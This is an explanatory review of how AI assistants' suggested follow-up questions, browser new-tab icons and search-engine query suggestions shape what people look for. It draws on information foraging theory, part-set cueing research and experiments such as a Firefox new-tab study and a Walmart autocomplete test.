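# How AI assistants' suggested next steps affect what people look for

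## How people choose where to look next

AI assistants such as ChatGPT often end an answer by suggesting what to ask or do next. They may offer to draw up a plan, for example, or show a row of questions that the person can click. Someone who accepts a suggestion saves effort and may learn about something she would never have thought to ask. But she may also never ask a question she already had in mind. Researchers in information seeking, who studied libraries, web links and search engines before they studied chatbots, have a theory that bears on which of these outcomes to expect.

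Suppose a gardener wants to know why the lower leaves of her tomato plants are turning yellow. She also means to ask whether a virus could be responsible and could spread to the peppers in the next bed. She asks an assistant the first question, and it replies that overwatering and a shortage of nitrogen are common causes and explains how to tell them apart. It then offers to write a watering schedule, and three suggested questions appear under the answer: how often to water in hot weather, which fertiliser to buy, and how to test the soil. She clicks on the watering question and spends the next twenty minutes learning about watering without asking about the virus.

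The closing offer and the three clickable questions are *assistant proposals*, which are next questions, topics or actions that a system offers without being asked. The virus question is a *self-originated question*, which the person formed without selecting or copying something on the screen. The proposals caused a *displacement* if she would have asked that question had the assistant stopped after its explanation. This is hard to tell from the exchange alone, since she may have dropped the virus question because the explanation persuaded her that she had been overwatering.

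### The rate of gain

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed information foraging theory at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in the 1990s. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, borrowed their models from optimal foraging theory, the branch of biology that explains how animals divide their time among sources of food. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, organised the theory into three sets of models: one for time spent in clusters of information, one for choosing which items to pursue, and one for judging value from cues. The premise is that people, like animals, tend towards habits that bring in a lot for the time they spend. The quantity to maximise is a rate:

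R = G / (T_between + T_within)

G is the value of the information gained. T_between is the time a person spends getting from one cluster of information, or *information patch*, to the next, and T_within is the time she spends extracting information from a patch. A patch can be a web page, a list of search results or a folder of documents. Value depends on the task the search is for. In their tests, Pirolli and Card measured it by counting relevant documents, which is convenient in a laboratory but rarely possible outside one. They expected people to *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough given limited time and knowledge, rather than compute the best possible rate.

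Most patches yield less the longer one stays, if only because relevant documents repeat each other. So when should a person leave? Write g(t) for the value gained after t minutes in a patch and t_b for the average journey between patches. The rate is then R(t) = g(t) / (t_b + t). *A random walk on Area Restricted Search* (2020) obtains the best moment to leave by differentiating this expression, and the derivative is zero when

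g′(t) = g(t) / (t_b + t) = R

A forager should leave a patch as soon as another minute there would yield no more than an average minute overall, counting time spent travelling between patches. This is the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976.

Suppose, as an example of the theorem, that the value a reader gets from a page grows with the square root of the time spent on it, so that four minutes yield twice as much as one. The best time to spend on each page then equals the time it takes to find a new one. Someone who needs four minutes to find each new page should read it for four minutes. The exact match is specific to the square root, but shorter searches favour shorter stays in other cases too. *Information foraging theory* (Bryant, 2014), a review for Canadian military intelligence, reproduces two graphs from Pirolli and Card showing that the best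 stay in a patch is shorter when travel between patches takes less time or when the gain inside the patch comes faster.

This part of the theory predicts that the gardener should leave each topic sooner and get through more topics in an hour, rather than search more narrowly, because composing a new question might take her half a minute and clicking one takes a second. But the theorem assumes a single travel time for the whole environment, and the suggestions shorten the trip to only three destinations. The trip to the virus question takes as long as it did before. Another difficulty, which Eliassen (2009) points out, is that a forager must know the average rate in the rest of the habitat to follow the theorem, and it can get that knowledge only through learning or inborn expectations.

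The narrowing prediction comes from the diet model, which deals with what a forager should consume. The forager ranks the available items by profitability, meaning expected gain divided by the time it takes to handle the item. Starting at the top, the forager adds items as long as each one's profitability is at least the average rate of gain from everything above it. Handling an item below that threshold would bring in less than spending the same time on the higher-ranked items. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail, which a person with better things to read should ignore however much of it arrives, because only its profitability matters. It also follows from the model that an optimal forager takes either every item at a given level of profitability or none.

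Suppose the gardener used to browse an old gardening forum that gave her three useful facts every ten minutes, while her other reading gave her two, so the forum belonged in her diet. If an assistant's suggestions raise the yield of her other reading to four, she should stop visiting the forum, even though the forum hasn't changed. *The Rising Entropy of English in the Attention Economy* (2021), which derives the same rules for media, explains that time spent in one patch is time away from the wider environment. Improving one source can therefore lead people to abandon another. The diet model treats this as good foraging, so arguments from outside the model are needed to decide whether a narrower search is a loss.

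### Judging a path by its scent

People usually have to guess what a path will yield, although the account so far assumes they know. They guess from visible cues, such as a link's wording, a picture or a name they recognise. The theory uses the term *information scent* for a person's estimate, based on these cues, of how valuable a path will be and how much time and effort it will take to follow.

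Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, present a computer model that calculates scent. Their example is a person who is looking for medical treatments for cancer and sees a link containing the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". These words tend to occur in the same texts as "medical" and "cancer", though none of them names the goal. For each pair of a link word and a goal word, the model measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance, and multiplies this by the attention the link word receives. It then adds up the results. Each extra word in a link adds less, and words beyond about the twentieth add almost nothing.

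The first version of the model assumed that a person weighs every link on a page before choosing. Fu and Pirolli compared it with detailed records of eight people doing two search tasks, and it matched their choices better than a model that used only a link's position on the page. But position and scent seemed to interact, which the first version did not account for. In the second version, the simulated user reads links one after another and clicks when one looks good enough given those already seen. This version fitted data from 74 people better than either the first version or the position model.

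These were ordinary web links, so applying the model to assistants' suggestions is an inference, but two features of the model carry over naturally. Scent rises sharply when a link repeats a word from the person's goal. An assistant that bases its suggestions on the conversation will often repeat the person's words, which gives the suggestions a strong scent wherever they lead. And if people accept the first option that is good enough, placing a suggestion at the end of the answer matters, because readers reach it before they have gone back over their own options.

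In *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018) varied scent and effort directly in an experiment with film recommendations. They asked paid online participants to pick a film they would like to watch at that moment from a row of posters like those on streaming sites. The weak-scent version showed only the posters, while the strong-scent version added details such as year, genre and star rating. In the low-effort version, a description opened when the mouse pointer rested on a film, while the high-effort version required a click on a button. Each participant chose twice, from separate sets of 1,155 films, with either the scent or the effort changed between rounds. Of the 578 people who finished, the researchers kept 444, after removing those who rushed, sat idle, reloaded the page or gave a low rating to the film they had just picked.

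Participants preferred strong scent to weak and hovering to clicking, and found both less demanding. They also took more serious looks (a click, or a pause of at least two seconds) when they could hover. With weak scent, they averaged 4.93 serious looks per session with hovering and 3.34 with clicking. With strong scent, the averages were 4.89 and 3.59. The strength of the scent mattered less. When hovering opened the description, weak scent raised the number of pauses longer than half a second from 8.55 to 11.09, probably because people had to look briefly at the description to learn what a film was, but the number of serious looks did not change reliably. The study found no direct effect of scent strength on how much people liked the films they lingered on, although stronger scent had been expected to lead them to films they liked better by keeping them from following unhelpful cues.

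Schnabel and colleagues made every film in a recommender easier to judge or to open, and neither change affected how many films people browsed or how long they took to decide. This is some evidence that easier access need not narrow a search, though it comes from an older kind of suggestion and a single choice worth a few minutes. More importantly, an assistant's suggestions make only three or four directions easier to judge or pursue, rather than all of them.

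Scent inside a chatbot may work differently again. *Conversations over Clicks* (Kim, Kosakovsky Pond and MacNeil, 2025) describes how the first author, a doctoral researcher in bioinformatics, spent two weeks learning about protein language models with a chatbot built on Llama 3, sending it 92 queries and keeping a journal. Bulleted lists and highlighted terms, which mark the valuable parts of a good tutorial, were a poor guide to value in the chatbot's answers. The researcher was mostly attracted to an unknown item in an otherwise familiar setting. In one episode, the chatbot helped to extract years from a column of text, then ended its answer by offering more help with regular expressions, a notation for describing text patterns. The offer was useless because the job was done and the researcher had framed the request with regular expressions in mind. At another point, the researcher scanned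 a list of techniques in an answer, recognised "clustering", and asked for an example of it. The chatbot had not suggested that question, but the idea clearly came from its answer.

This is one person's account of one chatbot, with a model from 2024, so it cannot show how common either episode is. It suggests that a proposal's influence depends on what the reader already knows, and that comparing answers with and without proposals will miss any influence the answers have on their own.

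### A menu that narrows one search and widens another

A small calculation shows how a few strong proposals can change the spread of a person's choices. Economists often describe a choice by giving each option i an attractiveness V_i, adding random noise, and letting the person take whichever option comes out highest. Daniel McFadden showed in 1974 that, for one convenient form of noise, the probability of choosing option i is

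P(i) = exp(V_i) / sum of exp(V_j) over all options j

This formula is called the softmax. Fu and Pirolli give it for the choice among links, with an extra parameter for the amount of noise, which is 1 here. Only differences in V affect the probabilities. Raising one option's V by 2 multiplies its odds against an unchanged option by about 7.4, while raising every option's V by 2 changes nothing. In terms of the formula, this is the trouble with the film experiment, where the scent of all the films rose together.

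*Breadth of inquiry* means how many distinct topics, aspects or sources a person looks into, and how evenly she spreads her effort over them. The *effective number of directions* combines both in a single figure, 2^H, where H = −sum of P(i) log2 P(i) is the Shannon entropy of the choice probabilities. It equals n when n directions are equally likely, and falls as the choices concentrate on fewer of them.

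The numbers in this example are invented. One person has five ideas about where to look next, all equally attractive at V = 1, so her effective number of ideas is 5. An assistant suggests three of them, which raises those three to V = 3. Each of the three now has a probability of about 31 percent and each of the other two about 4 percent, so her effective number drops to about 3.9. A second person starts with only two ideas, both at V = 1, and the assistant suggests three new ones at V = 3. The five probabilities are the same as in the first case, but his effective number rises from 2 to about 3.9.

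| Own ideas, all at V = 1 | What the menu does | Effective number before | Effective number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Raises three of them to V = 3 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Two | Adds three new ones at V = 3 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Five | Adds three new ones at V = 3 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Eight | Adds three new ones at V = 3 | 8 | 6.9 |

So the same menu can narrow one person's search and widen another's, and an average over both might show no change. The last two rows show that even new suggestions can narrow a search. Three new directions slightly widen the search of someone with five ideas of her own but narrow the search of someone with eight, because they draw most of the choices away from a longer list. The size of the effect depends on how strong the proposals are. If they had raised the first person's three ideas only to V = 2, her effective number would have been about 4.5.

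A person's search can widen even as the assistant's ideas largely displace his own. The second person now spreads his next steps over more directions, but about 92 percent of those steps go to the assistant's ideas. His own two ideas, which used to get all of his attention, share the remaining 8 percent. Someone who measured only breadth would record an improvement and miss this displacement.

### Three ways of ceasing to look

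The gardener never asked about the virus. One possible reason, which the softmax describes, is that another question was easier to ask. In that case, she still had the virus question in mind but chose one she could ask with one click. Her interest in viruses hasn't changed, and she might well ask about them on a day when the assistant suggests no next steps.

The question may also never have come to mind again. The formula only covers a list of options, so a question missing from the list has zero probability of being chosen, however valuable it would have been. Proposals may shorten the list, since psychologists have found that showing people some items from a set they have learned makes them recall fewer of the rest, an effect called part-set cueing. Proposals can also lengthen the list, as they did for the person with two ideas.

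The gardener may instead have ended her search early, once she had a plausible cause and a watering schedule. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) collects the stopping rules from foraging research. Besides Charnov's rule, these include leaving after a fixed time and leaving when a certain time has passed since the last find. The rules give different predictions about how suggestions affect a search. A person who stops after too long without a find will stay longer if every click brings some small new fact, while a person who allows herself ten minutes will search for the same time but look at different things.

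Stopping early can narrow a person's search more than proposals that favor some directions do. Suppose the first person in the constructed example takes five steps, choosing independently each time, and may repeat a direction. She visits 3.4 of her five directions on average without proposals and 2.9 with them. If she stops after three steps without proposals, she visits only 2.4 on average.

All three cases look the same in a record of the conversation, because none includes a question about a virus, but they call for different responses. If the person took an easier path, a designer could make other paths equally easy. That would do little for a person who has forgotten her question, and nothing for one who has left.

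### Whether the theory fits a chat

Pirolli and Card built their theory for collections of documents, and its patch models need separate patches that people can move between. In *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024) doubt that a chatbot provides separate patches. They compare two people who want to learn about mutual funds. One uses a search engine, judges each link by its title and snippet, and moves in and out of pages. The other asks a chatbot and gets one answer. His follow-up questions add text to the same conversation, so he stays in a single patch that grows as he works. One could treat each question and its answer as a small patch, but it is unclear where a patch ends if the next question is "can you put it in simpler terms?"

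The authors also argue that a person who sees one chat response, instead of a page of results, has no sense of opportunity cost because she can't see what she is passing up. She may never learn, in their view, that a better or simply different source exists. They propose that people rely on trust instead of scent, because before typing, a person has only her general expectation of how well the chatbot will do. These hypotheses come from what they call a thought experiment, and they had not yet tested them. As a precedent for their doubts, they cite earlier work in which people using screen readers, software that reads a page aloud, did not follow scent.

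If the objection is right, the marginal value theorem mostly does not apply to a chat. A person cannot compare the current patch with the average elsewhere if she cannot see any other patches, which is a severe form of Eliassen's difficulty. The diet model would also apply less well, because it ranks sources that the forager can tell apart. The idea that people weigh value against cost would still hold, and Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour keep it themselves. People skim the first lines of a response, notice how long it is, and decide whether to read on or rephrase.

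The objection is weakest for an assistant's suggested next steps. Three clickable questions under an answer are short, labelled paths that a person can judge before taking them, much like the links on a results page. They restore scent, the cues about where a path leads, to an environment that otherwise has little of it. But they don't restore the view of the alternatives, because the same system wrote both the answer and the suggestions, and the person can't see which questions it left out. Someone choosing among the suggestions may therefore feel that she has surveyed the options when she has seen only three of them. Whether people do feel this is an empirical question that the theory doesn't settle.

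*Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of how blind people solve technical problems with accessibility forums and with generative AI, keeps the existing vocabulary and treats both AI responses and forum threads as patches. It attributes the high effort of using the forums to weak scent, such as vague link labels and quoted text that runs into the replies. The theory can therefore organise observations in this setting, though organising what people report afterwards is an easier test than predicting what they will do.

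Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) depart further from the original foraging model. In *Information Farming*, they argue that people who use generative AI have begun to grow information instead of gathering it. The prompt is a seed. The person then asks for more detail, cuts what is superfluous, "weeds" out errors and invented citations, and takes away the result in the format she wants. Unlike a forager, who has to adapt to what is already there, she decides what information will exist. They compare this change to the spread of agriculture some 10,000 years ago, which left early farmers with a less varied diet. They warn that farming information may likewise reduce exploratory searching and strengthen people's existing beliefs.

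The farming picture is a less radical replacement for foraging theory than it sounds. Azzopardi and Roegiest describe the two practices as complementary, say that both aim at the most information per unit of effort, and accept that returns diminish in farming too. The rate R therefore still applies, but less of the time in its denominator goes on travel between sources and more on writing and correcting prompts. The farming picture also assumes that the person determines the supply of information, since she chooses the seed, which is the prompt. Assistant proposals put that assumption under strain. When the gardener clicks on the watering question, she is using a prompt that the assistant gave her. If most of a person's prompts come about in that way, she has less control over what she finds than the farming metaphor implies, and it is still an open question, as it was in foraging theory,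 which cues she follows and what she would have looked for without them.

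## Frequently visited sites on a browser's new tab page

One way to find out what people would look for without suggestions is to remove them for a few days and record what changes. In *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing*, Bharadhwaj and Srivastava (2018) did this with the browser's new tab page, which usually shows icons for sites the person already visits. These icons are an older kind of suggestion than an assistant's proposals and lead only to familiar sites, but both appear unasked when someone is deciding where to go next.

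### Two months with a changing page

Eighty volunteers installed an extension for the Firefox browser that replaced the new tab page with a lookalike. Every five days, the researchers switched the page remotely between four versions:

- Firefox's default icons, which reflect both how often and how recently the person visited a site
- icons for the person's most visited sites
- icons for the least visited sites, meaning those with the fewest visits but at least one
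- a blank page

Everyone started with the default icons, and the later order was pseudorandom. The unpaid volunteers knew that the researchers would study their browsing history but not that the page would change. They could delete private entries before handing over their logs, and none deleted more than 5%. Afterwards, the researchers asked how much anything about the displayed sites had bothered them, and 70 of the 80 answered 4 or less on a scale from 0 to 10. Most people probably didn't notice the switches, although someone can notice a change without being bothered by it.

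Participants visited 15% more distinct sites on average with a blank page than with the default icons, and the median increase was 12%. None of the eighty participants visited more sites with the default icons. Icons for the least visited sites had about the same effect as a blank page, while icons for the most visited sites made no reliable difference compared with the default. A small part of the 15% may be due to participants having about 5% more time with the blank page, which they had for 25.8% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the default icons.

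To find out which visits had changed, Bharadhwaj and Srivastava sorted them by how often the person visited the site and how she got there. *Habit* covers visits to the most visited quarter of a person's sites, and made up about 70% of page visits. *Exploration* covers visits to the least visited quarter, and made up about 9%. The researchers set aside visits that began with a link on another page, since the page's content had prompted them. *Pure exploration*, the narrowest category, covers visits to rarely visited sites that the person reached by typing in a new tab that showed no icon for the site.

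"Exploration" is too strong a word for visits to the least visited quarter of sites. Those sites still received about eight visits each over the two months, or roughly one a week, and the researchers acknowledge that an occasional trip to a bank's website would count. Bharadhwaj and Srivastava (2019) more accurately call these visits "uncommon" in *New Tab Page Recommendations Strongly Concentrate Web Browsing to Familiar Sources*, the conference version of the paper. Their share of all visits rose by about half when participants had a blank page or the least visited icons. Pure exploration also rose by about half, while the shares of habitual and link-driven visits hardly changed.

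### Typing with the icons in view

People can reach a site by typing in a new tab, where the icons are visible below the address bar, or by typing over the address of an open page, where they are not. Almost all of the increase in typed visits to rarely visited sites came from typing in new tabs. Typing over an open page's address led to such sites only slightly more often than before.

This comparison is the most informative in the study because the same people did both kinds of typing during the same weeks. If a blank page had made them more curious in general, or if they happened to be busy with unfamiliar tasks on those days, both kinds should have increased. These typed visits are also the browser's closest equivalent to questions people think of themselves, since the person visited a site the page did not display.

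Part of the increase may come from the definition of pure exploration, which excludes sites whose icons are displayed. The default icons favour recent visits, so a site that someone rarely uses but opened yesterday may have one. Typing its address would then count as pure exploration with a blank page but not with the default icons. This can't explain the whole increase, because overall exploration, which includes sites with icons, rose by a similar percentage. The researchers also counted a search result as typed if someone reached it by typing the search engine's address in a new tab, so "typed" covers more than remembered addresses.

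Exploration changed quickly after a switch. Bharadhwaj and Srivastava compared exploration in the last browsing session before a switch with that in the first session after it, ending a session whenever 30 minutes passed without a page view.

| Switch | Average change in exploration |
|---|---|
| Default icons to blank page | +33% |
| Default icons to least visited sites | +41% |
| Default icons to most visited sites | −1% |
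| Blank page to default icons | −36% |
| Least visited sites to default icons | −37% |
| Blank page to least visited sites | +12% |
| Least visited sites to blank page | −10% |

About 80% of the eventual increase in exploration appeared in the first session after the default icons disappeared, and exploration fell just as fast when they came back.

The differences between participants are surprisingly small, however. For the larger changes in the table, the standard deviation is only 3 to 5 percentage points. An average session had about 20 page visits, perhaps two of them to rarely visited sites. Going from two such visits to three is a 50% increase, and staying at two is no increase, so eighty people should differ far more than this. The figures may have been averaged in a way the paper does not describe. Results this uniform should be independently replicated, but no replication seems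 to have been published.

### Part-set cueing

The idea for the experiment came from part-set cueing, in which seeing part of a learned list makes it harder to recall the rest. The effect surprised the psychologist who discovered it because researchers in the 1960s had good evidence that hints help, as Lehmer (2018) recounts in *Effects of Retrieval Cues in Episodic Memory*. In 1966, for example, Tulving and Pearlstone found that people recalled many more words from a list when they were shown the names of the words' categories.

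In 1968, Slamecka expected that showing people some of the words on a list would similarly help them recall the rest. In his experiments, everyone studied a list, then one group tried to recall all of it while the other saw some of the words and tried to recall the rest. The group with hints recalled fewer of the words that neither group saw during the test. Roediger combined the two kinds of hint in *Inhibition in recall from cueing with recall targets* (1973). People who received category names and some words from the list recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who received only the category names.

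*Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) pooled 109 samples with 5,605 participants. Using some words as hints lowered recall of the others by 0.55 standard deviations in experiments that compared different people, and by 0.45 in experiments that tested the same people with and without hints. Correcting for studies that probably went unpublished reduced the second estimate to 0.36. The number of hints made no reliable difference, and as few as four have been enough to produce the effect.

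Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Lehmer and Bäuml (2018), in *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, describe three main explanations:

- **Blocking:** seeing some words strengthens them in memory, so they keep coming to mind in place of the others.
- **Inhibition:** people silently retrieve the words they see, and this suppresses the others.
- **Strategy disruption:** people have their own plan for recalling the list in a certain order, and the hints break it up.

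One way to compare these explanations is to remove the hints and test people again. If the hints only disrupted a plan, people should now recall the missing words, but if the hints suppressed those words, people may still be unable to recall them. Pepe and colleagues cite experiments with each result. They also cite many experiments in which both groups received the first letters of the missing words one at a time, so nobody could follow their own plan. The hints still lowered recall, which disruption alone can't explain. Lehmer and Bäuml conclude that none of the three explanations accounts for all the findings. Roediger thought his results ruled out theories based on associations between words, but Raaijmakers and Shiffrin, in *Search of Associative Memory*, later reproduced the effect with a mathematical model that relies heavily on such associations.

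If memory was involved in the browser experiment, the results fit blocking or a disrupted plan better than lasting suppression, because exploration mostly recovered within one session after the icons disappeared and typing in tabs without icons hardly changed.

The laboratory effect may not apply to websites. Wallner and Bäuml point out in *Part-list cuing with prose material* that most demonstrations used simple word lists and short delays. People have known many of their websites for months or years. In the studies of long-held knowledge that Pepe and colleagues review, hints impaired recall of celebrities' names, but two studies of US states had conflicting results. The effect also shrinks as more time passes between learning and recall, and hints can then even help. A possible reason, which Lehmer describes, is that a few items can help people recall the setting in which they learned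 the rest. In the same way, a familiar icon might remind someone of a related site.

### Memory, ease or habit

Clicking an icon on a new tab page is also easier than typing. A familiar logo has strong information scent and is one click away, so someone who opens a tab without a firm plan may click it instead of typing. They would then make fewer typed visits to other sites even if they remembered those sites perfectly. This would happen only in new tabs, where the icons are, and would stop as soon as the icons disappeared. The difference between new and open tabs and the speed of the change therefore fit this explanation as well as they fit memory interference.

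Bharadhwaj and Srivastava wrote in 2018 that their experiment could not separate memory from motivation. In the 2019 version, they attributed a very large part of the effect to memory interference, but they reported no new experiment that would justify the stronger conclusion.

The best evidence on this question comes from showing icons for the least visited sites. The 2018 paper notes that exploration rose about as much with these icons as with a blank page, and treats this as support for the memory explanation. But part-set cueing would predict that displaying some rarely visited sites makes the others harder to recall, and visits to those others still rose about as much as with a blank page. Ease of clicking is a simpler explanation, because neither page lets people reach a favourite site in one click. The memory explanation could still hold if only the icons of popular sites make other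 sites harder to recall, but in the laboratory a random selection of words is enough to cause the effect.

Among the participants who used phones or tablets, ten at most, exploration increased more than in the whole sample, by about 10 percentage points more with the least visited icons and 14 more with a blank page. This also hints that ease of clicking matters, because typing is more trouble on a small screen, while memory interference gives no obvious reason for the difference. A larger experiment could separate the two explanations by showing favourite sites as pictures that can't be clicked. The pictures should reduce typed visits to other sites only if memory interference plays a part.

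Habit may also play a part. After years of clicking the same few icons, people may treat a new tab as a way to reach those sites. Habits usually change slowly, so the jump in the first session suggests that habit was not the main cause. But 42 participants kept the extension after the two months. They saw the default icons for three weeks and then a blank page for seven, and their exploration kept rising throughout those seven weeks. Bharadhwaj and Srivastava conclude that the icons have both an immediate effect and a learned one. Interference from the icons alone can't explain an increase that continues for weeks after they are gone.

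This follow-up is weaker evidence than the main experiment. Everyone received the blank page last, and no group kept the icons for comparison, so any other trend over those weeks would look like an effect of the blank page. The definition of exploration could itself create such a trend. A site someone discovers in the final week has little time to accumulate visits, so it will probably fall in the least visited quarter. If the researchers calculated the quarters over the whole log, as they did in the main experiment, exploration would appear to rise towards the end. The 2019 version omits the follow-up.

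### How a few visits became half of all access

Bharadhwaj and Srivastava put pure exploration at about 3% of page visits where they define it, but at no more than 1% where they discuss the results. They do not explain the difference, though the higher figure may include typing in open tabs. They estimate the total change in behaviour at about 0.5% of page visits, which fits the lower figure. On that basis, a person would make perhaps 10 purely exploratory visits in every 1,000 page visits (about 50 sessions) with the default icons, and 15 with a blank page.

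The researchers built a simulation to show that a change this small could matter. It represents a person's websites as 20 points in two groups of ten. Each site has many links within its own group and a small probability, ε, of a link to any given site in the other. A simulated user follows links at random, with moves within a group representing habit and moves between groups representing exploration. For each value of ε from 0 to 0.2, in steps of 0.005, the researchers generated 100 networks and measured the *first hitting time*, the average number of moves a user needs to reach a particular site in the other group.

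The researchers report that participants' values of ε ranged from 0.005 to 0.07. Within this range, the hitting time falls roughly exponentially as ε rises, because each new bridge between the groups shortens many routes. The estimated probability that a user reaches a given site in the other group within 20 moves, the length of an average session, rises roughly linearly with ε. The researchers conclude that the icons make the median user reach diverse sources nearly 50% less often.

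"Nearly half" is probably too high even if the model is right. Exploration was about 50% higher without the icons, so it was about a third lower with them, like a drop from 15 visits to 10. If access is proportional to exploration, it should also drop by about a third. Switching back to the default icons lowered exploration by 36% to 37%, which suggests a similar figure.

The choice of ε is a more serious problem. The researchers define it as the ratio of exploration to habit. With exploration at 9% of visits and habit at 70%, the ratio would be about 0.13, well above the range they report, which fits pure exploration much better. Above about 0.1, the hitting time levels off and additional bridges hardly shorten the routes, so at 0.13 the icons would make much less difference to the simulated user.

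In the model, people also wander without a purpose, and any site in the other group counts as a diverse source. Simulated users can reach that group only by exploring, but real people often find new sources through links on the pages they read, and the icons did not measurably change those visits. The simulation makes it plausible that rare moves matter in a network with few connections between groups. But the loss the experiment measured directly was a drop in the number of different sites people visited.

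### Familiar sites and new questions

The number of sites people visited rose by 15%, but the number of topics they explored may have stayed the same or even fallen. The researchers counted all pages on the same web domain as one site, so a person who read about twenty subjects in an online encyclopedia would add only one site to her total, while reading the same news story on five sites would add five.

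New tab icons also show only sites a person has already visited, so they resemble a menu that repeats only some of that person's own ideas. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect that suggestions repeating familiar directions will displace a person's other ideas, but it can't show whether suggesting new directions would make up for the loss.

An assistant's suggestions also follow the conversation, while most of the icons stay the same whatever the person is doing. Participants explored less with the most visited icons than with the default icons, which take recent visits into account. Bharadhwaj and Srivastava suggest that considering recent context leaves more room for people's varied interests, but they call this speculative, and the number of different sites was nearly the same in both versions. Mozilla's *Suggesting where to go next with Predictive Newtab* describes an experimental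 Firefox feature that goes further by supplementing the fixed list with suggestions of where to go next. A test of that feature would be closer to a chat with an assistant.

The effect of suggestions may also depend on how carefully people consider them. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014 that people who followed the film recommendations on the website MovieLens received more varied recommendations than people who ignored them. Bharadhwaj and Srivastava suggest that people who consult a recommender are looking for something new and judge its suggestions, whereas people who open a new tab are usually on their way somewhere else and hardly think about the icons. Someone who has just read an assistant's answer falls between these two groups. She did not ask for suggestions, but she is already thinking about the subject and can judge whether a suggested question would help her. If Bharadhwaj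 and Srivastava are right, an assistant's suggestions should replace fewer of her own questions when she considers them carefully than when she clicks them out of habit.

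## Query suggestions and autocompletion in search engines

Search engines suggested queries long before chatbots existed, and researchers have studied these suggestions for longer than any other kind. They are more like an assistant's suggestions than the icons on a new tab page are, because they change with what a person is looking for and can lead them to something new. But they are an older kind of suggestion, so findings about them apply to assistants only by analogy.

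A search engine can make suggestions at three points. *Autocompletion* offers ways to finish a query while the person types it. *Related searches* are complete queries that appear next to or below the results. Google's *People also ask* box lists questions among the results. Clicking a question opens a short answer, usually an extract from a web page with a link to it, and brings up more questions.

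### How search engines choose what to suggest

An autocompletion system usually finds stored queries that match the letters typed so far, then ranks them by how likely the person is to want each one. The simplest way to estimate this is to count how often people have searched for each query. Some systems also predict which queries are about to become popular, or consider the person's own earlier searches.

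Rajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic De-boosting in e-commerce Query Autocomplete*, describe how Walmart's shopping site scores each query q from the past twelve months:

S(q) = a × ATC(q) + b × L(q) + c × imp(q)

ATC(q) is the number of times shoppers added an item to their cart after searching for q, L(q) is the number of items they clicked on, and imp(q) is the number of items the site showed them. Walmart sets the weights a, b and c so that the score predicts which queries will lead shoppers to add items to their carts in the next two weeks. A query that nobody typed in the past year has no score, so the site can't suggest it.

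Ranking by past behaviour can also exaggerate small differences in popularity. In an eye-tracking experiment that varied the quality of the ranking, people favoured the top of the list whether the ranking was good or bad. Suppose that people who type "tomato leaves" are equally interested in "yellow" and "curling", and that the first position raises a completion's attractiveness V by 1. Whichever completion comes first will get 73% of the clicks by the softmax formula. The log will then contain nearly three times as many clicks for that completion, even though people have no preference for it, and a system that learns from the log will keep it at the top.

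Related searches also usually come from logs. A search engine can link two queries because people who typed them clicked on the same pages, or because people often typed one after the other. Fujita, Dupret and Baeza-Yates (2012) found that shared clicks typically yield more specific versions of a query, while queries from the same session can also yield suggestions on a different topic. The choice of method therefore affects whether suggestions lead people deeper into a subject or away from it. Google has not explained in detail how it picks the questions for "People also ask".

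### Walmart's test of a more varied list

Popular queries are often different wordings of the same request. Someone who typed "kids med" on Walmart's site might see three suggestions that are all for the same thing, such as "kids medicine", "kids meds" and "medicine for kids".

Rajan and colleagues changed the ranking to push near-duplicates down. Their system takes 50 matching queries and works down the list, comparing each query with those above it using a language model's numerical representations of meaning. It moves near-duplicates to around position 20. It keeps them, although deleting them would have been simpler, because a shopper who typed the beginning of a deleted wording might have seen no suggestions.

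The researchers first tested the new ranking on old search logs, using a standard measure called *mean reciprocal rank*. It gives each suggestion that a past shopper clicked a score of 1 if the ranking puts it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, then averages the scores. The more varied list scored worse. To see why, suppose that 50 of 100 past shoppers clicked "kids medicine" in first place, 30 clicked "medicine for kids" in second and 20 clicked "kids meds" in third. The old ranking scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.72. Moving the second and third suggestions to positions 20 and 21 lowers the score to about 0.52. Their replacements add nothing to the score, because past shoppers had little or no chance to click them. A designer who relied on this measure would reject the more varied list without finding out whether people wanted it.

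Walmart then ran an A/B test that randomly assigned equal shares of its search traffic to the old and new rankings. With the new ranking, cart additions from searches rose by 0.34% in the iPhone app and 0.69% on the web. Views of "null" pages, presumably those with no results, fell by 1.00% in the app and 4.35% on the web. Orders and total sales did not change reliably.

Rajan and colleagues credit these gains to more diverse queries, but the test measured shopping outcomes, not how widely people searched. Shoppers may have looked for a wider range of things, or they may have found the one thing they wanted sooner. Clicks before each addition to the cart fell slightly, by 0.4% on the web, which fits the second possibility at least as well. The test does show that a list of suggestions can be more varied without being less useful, even when predictions based on the logs suggest otherwise.

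### Where search terms come from

People can pick up ideas from a search system without clicking on its suggestions. Hienert and Lusky (2018), in *Where Do All These Search Terms Come From?*, tracked the eyes of 16 students and 16 postdoctoral researchers using Sowiport, a digital library for the social sciences. Each started from a document about educational inequality and had ten minutes to find similar ones. In 64 of the 82 searches they typed (78%), the person had already looked at the search term on the screen for at least 104 milliseconds, about as long as it takes to recognise a word.

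Only 8 of the 82 searches used a term suggested as people typed, while 42 used a term from the pages describing individual documents, mostly from titles and keywords. On average, people typed a term almost four minutes after first seeing it. Nearly a third of the participants altered what they had seen, for example by translating a German term into English or joining two terms together.

Hienert and Lusky then examined nine years of Sowiport's logs, using 96,067 sessions in which people had a chance to pick up terms. About 38% of the typed search terms had appeared earlier in the same session, all of them in result lists or on document pages. Term suggestions supplied only 2.9%, apparently in addition to the 38%.

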